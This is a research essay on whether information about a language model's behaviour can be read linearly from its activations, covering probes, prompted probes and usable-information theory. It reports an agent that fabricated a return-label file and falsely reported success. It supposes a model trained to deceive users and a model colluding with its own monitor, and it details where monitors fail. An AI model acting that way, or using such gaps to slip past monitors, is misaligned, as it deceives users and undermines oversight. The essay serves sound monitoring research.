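# Is information about a language model's behaviour linearly represented in its activations, or only implicit in its weights?

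## The question and the background it needs

Activation monitoring means checking a language model by reading the numbers it computes internally as well as the text it writes. For example, a user asks a model which country Hungerford is in. The model has processed the question but has not started its reply, and the company running it wants to know whether that reply will be false. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) set up this situation with six open-weight models in *No Answer Needed*. They recorded each model's internal numbers at the end of the question, let the model answer, graded the answer, and trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the numbers.

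The company could instead add its own question after the user's, asking whether the model can answer correctly, then run the model a little further and read the result. This takes more computation, and it might draw on knowledge that none of the earlier numbers represented. Whether it does is an open question, which Tillman and Mossing (2025) raised at the end of *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*.

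The stakes are low in the Hungerford example, but they rise when models act on a user's behalf. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked an agent to return a cabinet and forward the return-label email to a friend. The attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another created its own "return label" file under the original filename, emailed it, and reported success. The second agent's run received the higher task-completion score.

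### What one forward pass computes

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever text the model processes. The model applies them to each text in a series of steps, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes for the architecture that most current models share.

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a weight matrix. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector it received. Leaving out a normalisation step, the vector $x_i^l$ for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

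$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_1^{l-1},\dots,x_i^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^l(x_i^{\text{mid}}).$$

These running vectors are the activations. There is one for every token at every layer, each typically a few thousand numbers long.

Attention moves information between tokens. The weights turn each token's activation into a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query of token $i$ with the keys of token $i$ and all earlier tokens, turns the matches into proportions that add up to one, and adds up the corresponding values in those proportions. The feed-forward block works on each token separately. Ferrando and colleagues report a well-known interpretation of this block as a kind of memory. In this interpretation, one weight matrix holds patterns, a second holds a vector for each pattern, and the block adds a vector to the extent that the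 current activation matches its pattern. If this is right, a model can store a great deal of information that doesn't affect its activations on a given text, because nothing in the text matches the relevant patterns.

After the last layer, a weight matrix converts the last token's activation into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits become probabilities for the next token. Running the model once over a text is called a forward pass.

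Because tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, a language model doesn't have to recompute everything for each new token in its reply. As *TokenGate* (2026) describes, the model usually processes the whole input once and stores every layer's keys and values in a key-value cache, then generates one token at a time, reading from the cache and adding to it. *Curved Inference* (2025) points out that the activations of earlier tokens stay frozen during generation. So if a monitor appends a question to the text, the activations on the original text don't change, and the new tokens can access that text only through the cache. The cached keys and values are earlier activations multiplied by weights, and *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues formally that they carry no information beyond those activations. Anything else that appears after the question has to come from the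 wording of the question and from what the weights do with it.

### Training and scoring a linear probe

A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from activations while the model itself stays unchanged. A researcher picks a layer and a token position, often the last token, runs the model over a set of labelled texts, and saves the activation $h$ for each. The probe's score is

$$\text{score}(h) = w \cdot h + b,$$

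where $w$ is a vector of the same length as $h$ and $b$ is a single number. Training means finding a $w$ and $b$ that give high scores to positive examples and low scores to negative ones. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trace the technique to work by Alain and Bengio in 2016. The usual recipe is logistic regression, which squashes the score into a probability and penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

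Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues computed $w$ more simply, as the difference between the average activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for questions it got wrong. Their score is the projection of $h - \mu$ onto $w$, where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. Multiplying this out gives the same form, $w \cdot h + b$, up to scale. Fitting it to 10,000 saved activations took under three minutes on an ordinary processor. They chose this method over a more flexible classifier to test whether a single direction separates the two groups. A sufficiently flexible classifier can compute an answer itself from other information in the activations, so its success would be weaker evidence of what the model had already worked out.

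Researchers also choose the layer and token position, and one who tries many combinations and reports only the best result will overstate how well the method works. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) guards against this by fitting a separate probe for each combination, selecting one, and running only that probe on the test data, a single time.

The most common measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.0. It doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing methods but somewhat misleading for judging a monitor. Suppose 2% of harmless texts score above every harmful text, and the other 98% score below all of them. The AUROC is 0.98, but an operator who accepts false alarms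 on at most 1% of harmless texts has to set the threshold above every harmful text, so the probe catches none of them.

Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of real cases the probe detects when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of harmless ones. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences. Their best design averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on the datasets they used for development. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, their best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best monitor built from a separate language model. If a thousand of a million conversations were high-stakes, such a probe would raise about 430 correct alarms and 10,000 false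 ones.

Sometimes the right baseline for a probe's AUROC is higher than 0.5. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. The probe's AUROC is 0.881, but it should be compared with the 0.657 that prompt length alone gives, presumably because longer tasks tend to be harder.

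### Probing, asking, and doing both

Tillman and Mossing illustrate their methods with a monitor for violence and the passage "Bob punches Joe". A standard probe reads activations on the passage itself, in this example at the last token. A prompted probe reads activations after the passage and a suffix, an instruction to evaluate whether the passage contains violence and answer Yes or No. Both probes are linear classifiers trained on labelled examples.

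The third option is to leave out the classifier and use the model's own answer. Tillman and Mossing subtract the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes", a quantity referred to below as the answer margin. This needs no labelled examples. Each logit is a linear function of the last token's final activation (again leaving out normalisation), so the answer margin is a linear readout, as a probe is. Its direction comes from the model's weights, whereas a prompted probe learns its direction from labels and can read from an earlier layer. In a short post about the paper, Tillman and Mossing describe the prompted probe as a combination of "just asking the model" and activation probing, which seems right. A model can also report on itself in words. For comparison with their probe, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had each model state a confidence between 0 and 100% that it would answer correctly.

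A monitor can add a suffix without disturbing the user's conversation. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) append 29 tokens on a temporary branch of the key-value cache, read the probe at the end of them, and then restore the cache, so the reply is byte-for-byte the same as it would have been without the monitor. Tillman and Mossing instead rewrote chat transcripts as plain text before adding the suffix, so their prompted and standard probes differ in how the model received the passage as well as in the question that follows it.

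### Tillman and Mossing's question

In their words, the question is whether information about a model's behaviour is "linearly represented on activations for some prompt, or encoded only implicitly in the weights". Roughly, in the first case a linear probe with fixed $w$ and $b$ can read the information off the activations, and in the second the model would have to do further computation with its weights before a probe could read it. The phrase "for some prompt" is a little loose, because a monitoring question is also a prompt, and a prompted probe that succeeds has found a linear representation on the activations after that question. For monitoring, the important distinction is between activations on the original text and activations that exist only because someone added a question.

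A prompted probe might reach both kinds of information. In the Hungerford example, the monitor could append the question "Will your answer be correct?" Attention lets the tokens of this added question collect information that the activations on the user's question already express, including pieces scattered over several tokens. The added tokens' own activations concern correctness as well as towns, so they may match patterns in the feed-forward weights that nothing in the user's question matched. Whatever the weights store alongside those patterns then enters the activations for the first time. The probe reads the activations at the last token, by which point the two kinds of information have mixed.

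This mixing also makes the question hard to settle. If a prompted probe outperforms a standard one, the suffix may have drawn new information out of the weights, or it may only have gathered information that was already in the activations. Tillman and Mossing's evidence on this is indirect. They compared prompted probes with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The sparse autoencoder probes used each feature's highest value across all the tokens of a passage, which can pool only information that is already represented almost linearly at some token. The two approaches sometimes performed about equally well, so Tillman and Mossing tentatively suggested that information implicit in the weights may not be much help for monitoring.

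### What counts as information about behaviour

At least three different things go by this name, and there is no reason to expect one answer for all of them.

One kind of label describes a property of the text. A passage in which Bob punches Joe contains violence whichever model processes it. Tillman and Mossing's labels for violence and harassment are of this kind, because experts assigned them by hand to 2,610 passages without reference to any model. Strictly speaking, such a label describes a model's behaviour only when the model wrote the passage.

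Another kind of fact concerns this model's behaviour on this text, such as that its answer to the question about Hungerford will be wrong. A different model might get it right. For their test of false answers, Tillman and Mossing sampled five answers to each question from the same version of GPT-4o whose activations they were probing, and kept only the questions on which all five were right or all five wrong. But the text alone can help predict facts of this kind. Most models get obscure questions wrong, so a probe could do fairly well just by recognising obscurity. This is why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained classifiers on a numerical summary of each question from a separate OpenAI model, which contains no information about the state of the model under test. Zhang and colleagues trained their probes for false reports on the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed agents'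 transcripts. GLM-4.7-Flash was not one of the nine models whose behaviour they had evaluated, so the probes had no access to the internal state of the agent that wrote each transcript. They may well catch false reports, but only from the transcript's text.

The remaining one is a disposition, which is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not the current text triggers it. Suppose a developer trains a model to deceive users about the safety record of one company's products and to be honest about everything else. The model still has that tendency while it processes a request for a bread recipe. But the request doesn't trigger it, and it is hard to see why the activations should express it when it doesn't help predict the next word. Dispositions are also hard to test for, because the label is the same for every text within a single model. A researcher who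 wants negative examples has to use other models or compare texts that trigger the behaviour with texts that don't, which is a different test.

Dispositions look like the best candidates for information that is implicit only in the weights, but Tillman and Mossing did not test them. Their four tasks covered violence, harassment, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews, so their suggestion that the weights add little can apply only to properties of texts and facts about particular answers.

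### Cost and trust

The answer greatly affects how much a monitor costs to run. A standard probe adds only a multiplication and a sum to activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every interaction with a second language model of comparable ability could double the cost of running the first. They estimate that their own probes, which look for requests to help with cyberattacks, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues estimate a difference of about a million times, excluding the cost of computing the activations.

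Adding a question takes an intermediate amount of computation. If the question is added on a branch of the cache, the model processes a few dozen extra tokens. In Tillman and Mossing's version, the model has to process the reformatted conversation again, once for all categories if only the suffix names the category, or once per category if the instructions before the passage name it. If standard probes can already read everything of interest, this extra computation is wasted. If some dispositions become readable only after a question, a monitor made of standard probes will miss them however many labelled examples it is trained on.

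The other consideration is whether the model's answer to a monitoring question can be trusted. McKenzie and colleagues found that language models often refused to classify the conversations in their evaluation data, so they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two prewritten verdicts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separate true from false statements in a model's middle layers, and concludes that an incorrect answer does not necessarily mean the model was unable to distinguish true from false.

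Tillman and Mossing have a more serious worry about monitors that share weights with the model they monitor. Training might reward the model for passing its own unsafe outputs as safe, and the monitoring question could then trigger this collusion. A standard probe can't trigger it because it runs no extra forward pass. They think their strong results on false answers show that collusion is not yet a problem, but they concede that nobody had shown the technique to work when training gives a model a strong incentive to collude. A prompted probe is less exposed than the answer margin because it learns its own direction and can read from a layer before the final one. But it still reads activations that the question produced, and those would also change if the model handled monitoring questions differently.

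## What "linearly represented" and "implicit in the weights" mean

A model with weights $W$ computes an activation $h(x; W)$ on a text $x$, at the layer and token the monitor reads. When the monitor appends a question $q$, it reads $h(x+q; W)$ instead, usually at the last token of the longer text. A standard probe is a linear function of $h(x; W)$, and a prompted probe is a linear function of $h(x+q; W)$.

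Both expressions contain $W$, so "in the activations" and "in the weights" are not mutually exclusive. Facts can differ in how much more computation with the weights they need before a linear probe can read them.

Adding a question can change the activations a great deal. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, trained probes for four affective states, such as sad versus happy, in eight models. Asking a model to rate its own state moved the probe's score at the start of the reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same position after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the score just as far. So a prompted probe measures activations that the question has changed, rather than a cleaner version of $h(x; W)$.

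### Why Shannon information can't settle the matter

An obvious way to make Tillman and Mossing's question precise is to ask how much information the activations contain about the label. In Shannon's theory, the information that an activation gives about a label $Y$ is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(Y; h(X)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h(X)).$$

Here $X$ is a randomly chosen text and $H$ is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

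In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied this measure to BERT, an older language model, and to labels such as parts of speech. Once the weights are fixed, the activations are a deterministic function of the text. Applying a function to data can't increase the information the data gives about anything else (the data-processing inequality), so the activations can't contain more information about $Y$ than the text does. They also assume that no two texts produce exactly the same activations. If so, someone with unlimited computing power could work backwards from the activations to the text, so the activations can't contain less information either.

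The same reasoning covers a monitoring question, because the monitor adds the same $q$ to every text:

$$I(Y; X) = I(Y; h(X; W)) = I(Y; h(X+q; W)).$$

By this measure, no question can ever add information. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the text and the weights also determine its behaviour, so for a given model, the text alone contains all the information about what the model will do with it. This is little use to a monitor, because the only way to extract that information may be to run the model.

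Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the best-performing probe they can find, however complex, because learning a task and finding that the activations encode it are the same in information terms. But their experiments show the limits of this view. BERT's activation for a word should contain at least as much information about the word's part of speech as a fixed vector for that word, because the activation also identifies the word. Yet in six of eleven languages, they estimated no more information in BERT's activations than in fastText's fixed word vectors. They attribute this to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and call for a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract.

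### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer such a definition. They first choose a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers. Each reader $f$ takes an input, or no input at all (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for each possible label. The family must also allow a reader to ignore its input. They then define

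$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any permitted reader can achieve. The loss is large when the reader assigns a low probability to the true label. The second quantity, called $\mathcal{V}$-information, is how much lower this minimum is with the input than without it.

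$\mathcal{V}$-information equals Shannon information if $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains only logistic regression probes, it measures how much better the best linear probe predicts $Y$ than the base rate does. We can therefore define "linearly represented" fairly exactly as $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X; W) \to Y)$ being high when $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of linear probes.

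Computation can increase $\mathcal{V}$-information, but not Shannon information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power can decrypt it, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. But an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a lot from the plain one.

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes $\mathcal{V}$-information as a generalisation of Shannon information that depends on the observer. A forward pass over an added question $q$ can act like decryption, making $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X+q; W) \to Y)$ larger than $I_{\mathcal{V}}(h(X; W) \to Y)$ although the Shannon information is the same.

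The definition refers to the best reader in the family, which a researcher with few labels may not find. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error, and the bound typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. So a question that helps only when labels are scarce may just have made a good probe easier to find, without making the label more linearly readable. This matters for Tillman and Mossing's results, because their prompted probes outperformed standard probes by the most when labels were scarcest.

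### A toy example

Suppose the activation at one token stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Here $a$ is $+1$ if the user writes in English and $-1$ if the user writes in French, and $b$ records an attached document's language in the same way. All four combinations are equally common. The model misreports the document whenever the two languages match, that is, whenever $ab = +1$.

A linear probe on this token computes $w_1 a + w_2 b + c$. The two misbehaving combinations score $c + (w_1 + w_2)$ and $c - (w_1 + w_2)$, and the two harmless ones score $c + (w_1 - w_2)$ and $c - (w_1 - w_2)$. Both pairs are symmetric around $c$, so whenever one misbehaving case scores higher than a harmless one, the other misbehaving case scores lower than the other harmless one. The AUROC is therefore 0.5 for any $w_1$ and $w_2$. Logistic regression can do no better than set both weights to zero and give every case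 a probability of one half, so the $\mathcal{V}$-information is zero bits.

(An AUROC of 0.5 doesn't quite mean that every linear probe is useless here. With $w_1 = w_2 = 1$ and a high threshold, a probe would flag only the cases where both languages are English, which catches half the misbehaviour with no false alarms. Logistic regression wouldn't find this probe, because its loss is lowest at zero.)

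Now the monitor adds a question about whether the model will misreport the document. Attention copies $a$ and $b$ to the last token, where another number $g$ is 1 if the question is present and 0 if it isn't. Two units in a feed-forward block then compute

$$m = \text{relu}(a + b - 2(1-g)) + \text{relu}(-a - b - 2(1-g)),$$

where relu replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the question, neither unit can rise above zero, so $m = 0$ for every text. With the question, $m$ is 2 when the languages match and 0 when they differ. A linear probe that reads $m$ has an AUROC of 1.0, and the $\mathcal{V}$-information is now one bit. The Shannon information was one bit all along.

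The activations contained the languages of this user and this document, as the numbers $a$ and $b$, and the weights contained the rule for which combinations are bad. Determining whether this combination was bad required both, and the question caused the model to apply the rule to $a$ and $b$. Tillman and Mossing's two alternatives are therefore not exclusive.

A model that misreports the document must use the match between the languages by the time it writes the false words, whether or not anyone has asked. A probe at that point might find $m$ or something like it, although the network could also produce the false words without computing a separate flag for misbehaviour. A rule that runs only when someone asks is therefore most plausible when the monitor reads the activations before the reply begins, or when the current text doesn't trigger the behaviour.

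Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, study a similar relationship between a text and an added question. For a question such as "Is the text written in English?", they sort texts by whether the model's most likely next token after the question is "yes" or "no". A model has the property they call relational linear probing if a linear classifier can separate the two groups using the activations on the texts without the question. The toy model lacks this property for the monitor's question. They prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same next-token probabilities have such a property or none do, so it need not be an accident of how one network arranges its activations. But the result concerns the final vector from which a model predicts the next token, whereas monitors often read earlier layers. Tillman and Mossing, for example, read activations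 about three quarters of the way through the network.

### Four cases

Small changes to the toy produce four cases, which call for different monitors.

| Case | Before any question | Standard linear probe | What a question can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | A direction at some token tracks the label | Works at the right layer and token | Move the information to a convenient token |
| Nonlinear or scattered | The model has worked out the label or evidence for it, but no single direction at one token captures it | Fails, or works only partly | Gather the pieces or rewrite them in linear form |
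| Computed on request | The activations contain the inputs and the weights contain the rule | Fails, unless the inputs happen to correlate with the label | Make the model apply the rule |
| Constant | The fact concerns the weights and no text mentions it | Has nothing to separate within one model | Bring the fact into the activations |

The information in the toy example becomes linearly represented if the model computes $m$ on the passage itself. The representation is nonlinear if the model computes the answer but stores it as, for example, a number that is 0 for misbehaviour and either $+1$ or $-1$ otherwise. A linear probe can't separate 0 from a mixture of $+1$ and $-1$, but a probe that squares the number can.

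Information may often be scattered across tokens. Tigges and colleagues found that models summarise sentiment at intermediate tokens such as punctuation marks and certain nouns. Citing this work, Tillman and Mossing hypothesise that a monitoring question makes the model collect such summaries at the last token, with roughly the same effect as the pooling in their sparse autoencoder probes. If they are right, the question removes the need to search the earlier tokens but doesn't require any rule that the model hadn't already applied.

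Information encoded nonlinearly in the activations is hard to distinguish from information the model computes only when asked, because a flexible enough probe could recover the label from $h(x; W)$ in both cases. They differ in whether the model has already applied the rule, which the probe's score doesn't show.

### Why a constant can't be a direction within one model

In the earlier example of a model trained to deceive users about one company's products, the label never varies within the model, so its entropy is zero and there is no information about it to find. AUROC is also undefined, because there are no negative examples.

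The training could still have left a mark on every activation. Suppose it added the same vector $d$ to all of them, so that $h(x; W_1) = h(x; W_0) + d$, where $W_0$ and $W_1$ are the weights before and after training. A probe on the trained model then computes

$$w \cdot h(x; W_1) + b = w \cdot h(x; W_0) + w \cdot d + b.$$

The term $w \cdot d$ raises every score by the same amount, as a change in $b$ would, so it can't help rank one text above another.

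But a researcher who pools activations from both models can use $d$ to tell them apart. With $w = d$, the trained model's activation on any text scores higher than the original model's on the same text. Whether one threshold works for all texts depends on how large $d$ is compared with the variation between texts along that direction. Pimentel and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, because it assumes fixed weights, whereas here the label depends on the weights and the texts contain no information about it.

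A probe that separates two models may be detecting any difference between them, including a side effect of training unrelated to deception. To rule this out, a researcher needs several models, including some that had similar training but did not become deceptive.

Adding the same question to every text doesn't solve the problem if the model always answers "Yes", because the prompted probe then has no negative examples either. The monitor can compare the answer with a fixed standard, such as an answer margin of zero, or vary the question instead of the text. For example, it could ask about a hundred companies, only one of which the model lies about. The label then differs between questions, and a probe trained on some tendencies might detect others.

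### When the probe learns the rule itself

In the toy example, a nonlinear probe with two hidden units could learn to compute $ab$ from $a$ and $b$ and reach an AUROC of 1.0 on the passage token. It would reach the same AUROC if a researcher had invented the labels and the weights contained no such rule.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, another older language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising which word has which tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

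On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe had an accuracy of 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did nearly as well on arbitrary labels. Accuracy and selectivity can also favour different layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

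Control tasks are harder to use for monitoring. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that they suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. This is presumably because most passages appear only once. If each passage gets a random label, a probe can't learn anything from the training data that applies to the test data, so even a very flexible probe would score about 0.5 on the control.

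One solution is to create control labels by shuffling the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether an activation transplanted from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position. On average, the real probes' AUROC exceeded the control probes' by 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. A test of probes for false answers could similarly shuffle labels among questions on the same topic.

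Selectivity is also an awkward way to compare standard and prompted probes. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it the least selective probe by this measure, although other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper explains that activations can contain the information needed to predict labels even when those labels are random. Each control label depends on the word, and the activations identify the word. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that a property is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, says only that low selectivity leaves open whether the probe has exploited spurious features.

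A probe with high selectivity may still be detecting a property that merely accompanies the label in the training data. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports a probe for malicious requests in a small Gemma model that scored 99.6 on data like its training data, but 29.5 and 34.2 on two other collections of malicious requests. To test whether such probes learn surface patterns, the paper compares them with naive Bayes classifiers that use only short sequences of words. If a probe will be used as a monitor, testing it on new kinds of data is probably at least as important as running a control task.

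### Decodable information and information the model uses

Even a selective probe that works on new data shows only that the activations contain some information, not that the model uses it. Belinkov describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which every example in a model's training data had the same value of some property, so the property couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations.

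To test whether a model uses a feature, a researcher changes the activation and observes the effect on behaviour. The early results that Belinkov reviews are mixed. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for whether a subject is singular or plural to adjust a language model's activations, and the model did better on examples designed to test subject-verb agreement. They concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues repeatedly trained linear probes and removed each direction the probes found. Some properties that probes could read very well mattered little for predicting words, so the team concluded that probes don't always find features the model uses. Both conclusions can be right, since the model may use some of the properties that probes can read but not others.

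A monitor can sometimes work using information that the model represents but doesn't use. For example, a probe that detects wrong answers by recognising obscure questions works whether or not the model's representation of obscurity affects its output, though the probe may fail when the link between obscurity and error changes.

Causal tests can also show that a model uses a direction without showing that the direction represents the behaviour. In the toy example, changing $a$ from $-1$ to $+1$ always changes the model's behaviour, so the model uses $a$. But the change causes misbehaviour when $b = +1$ and prevents it when $b = -1$. Intervening on one input to a rule can therefore have large effects on individual texts that cancel out on average. To show that a direction represents the behaviour itself, a researcher would want to see that pushing activations along it moves the behaviour the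 same way across many different texts. The same standard applies to tests that erase directions or swap weights between models.

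## Predicting behaviour from activations the model has already computed

If a model represents what it will do before it starts to reply, a standard probe on the prompt's activations should be able to predict it. Several teams' probes have predicted many kinds of behaviour better than chance. It is less clear whether these probes detect the model's upcoming behaviour or only the topic or difficulty of the prompt.

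The usual check is a text-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the same label from the words without using the model's activations. The simplest uses only the length of the prompt. Another common choice is TF-IDF, which counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that are rare elsewhere. A stronger baseline uses an embedding, the kind of numerical summary from a separate model that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used. A probe that beats its baseline hasn't necessarily found a plan, because a better text classifier might match it. There is little reason to think a probe uses anything specific to the model if it can't beat TF-IDF.

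### Forecasts from the end of the prompt

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt, at layer 18 of 32. The probes predicted which answer the model would give after writing an explanation. They did better than random guessing on all eight multiple-choice datasets. They predicted the model's answer 88% of the time on ARC, a set of science questions, but did poorly on MMLU, MedMCQA and PiQA.

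Because of this spread, Ashok and May allowed the probe to abstain. They used held-out data to find a confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. Above that threshold, they used the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation. Otherwise, they had the model write it. Across 27 text-classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points.

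They then applied the method to other behaviours. When the probe was confident, it predicted whether the model would decline to answer with over 90% accuracy. It was confident on more than 15% of the questions in one dataset of answerable and unanswerable questions, and on 44% in another. For refusals of malicious requests, it was confident on 83% of prompts. Failures to produce a required JSON format were harder to predict, and the probe abstained every time on one of three datasets. It was confident about whether the model would be unsure of its answer in only about 4% of cases.

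Ashok and May's main experiments compare these probes with chance rather than with a text-only baseline. This matters most for refusals, because the prompts mixed malicious and benign requests and the model was instructed to refuse the malicious ones, so the probe may have detected only malice. Sentiment and toxicity have the same problem, because the model's answer usually follows from an obvious property of the text. The multiple-choice results are harder to attribute to surface features of the text, since word counts are little help in predicting which option is right. These results fit the linear case, in which the model has often determined its answer by the end of the prompt and a linear probe can read it.

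Probe accuracy depended heavily on token position. On one reading-comprehension dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. But the prompts ended with "Explanation:", which is a cue to start working on an answer. The standard probe is therefore somewhat like a prompted one here, although nobody added the cue for monitoring.

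Ashok and May's probes were close to random at predicting whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong. They suggest that a linear probe can use only knowledge that the activations encode well, and that a model may lack the knowledge to spot its own errors. That explanation seems too general, because other teams have predicted errors with some success.

### Forecasts of success and failure

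*LLMs Encode Their Failures* describes probes that predict whether a model will solve maths and coding problems. The probes use activations from the last few tokens of the prompt's formatting, which come after the user's problem and before the model's first word. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B always picked its most likely next token, a linear probe predicted its success on maths problems with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for prompt length. But for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B under the same conditions, prompt length predicted success better than the linear probe did, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.68.

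To test whether these probes only detect difficulty, the paper uses competition problems whose difficulty for humans is known from secondary-school students' results. Linear probes ranked the problems by human difficulty very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Their correlation with the model's own success rate was only 0.40 to 0.64. But probes trained to predict the failures of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, did so better than the human difficulty ratings, so they detect something other than how hard people find a problem. This could still be what makes a problem hard for language models in general, which a probe on a different model's activations might detect equally well.

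GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons before answering. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three maths datasets, for predicting whether the most common of five sampled answers would be correct.

| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | TF-IDF | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
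| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

At high effort, the nonlinear probe, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, scored 0.76 and the linear probe scored 0.64. The paper's interpretation is that the activations still contain the success signal, but in a form that a linear probe can't separate. If so, this is an example of the nonlinear case.

This result warrants caution. One of the three datasets, AIME-2025, has only 30 test problems, and the model failed just two of them at high effort. If the average weights the datasets equally, a difference of 0.36 on those 30 problems could produce the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.76. When the probes instead predicted the model's success rate on the competition problems, the nonlinear probe's correlation at high effort was 0.11, against 0.40 for the linear probe. A high score may also mean that the nonlinear probe learned a rule of its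 own, as any flexible probe can.

The linear probe's decline may have a simpler explanation, which is that the outcome itself became harder to predict as effort increased. TF-IDF and prompt length also became worse predictors, although the text of the problems hadn't changed. The outcome presumably depended more on reasoning that the model had not yet done. If so, neither the activations nor any added question could supply all of the missing information.

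### Forecasts made while the model reasons

Random sampling also limits what a probe can forecast from a prompt, because the model and the prompt often determine only the probability of a behaviour. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sampled ten replies to each prompt from four reasoning models and checked for six behaviours, including complying with harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in a document, and siding with a user who was in the wrong. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some replies but not in others.

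Kortukov and colleagues therefore tried to predict the probability of a behaviour repeatedly as the model reasoned. They cut each reply off at the end of every sentence, sampled at least ten new continuations from that point, and used the share that showed the behaviour as the label. They trained a linear probe to predict this share from a middle-layer activation at the end of the sentence. Across 24 combinations of model and behaviour, the probe was 64% to 91% accurate at predicting whether the behaviour was more likely than not, and its accuracy exceeded 70% in 20 of them. Nonlinear probes were typically only slightly better, so most of the information that the probes could extract was linearly represented.

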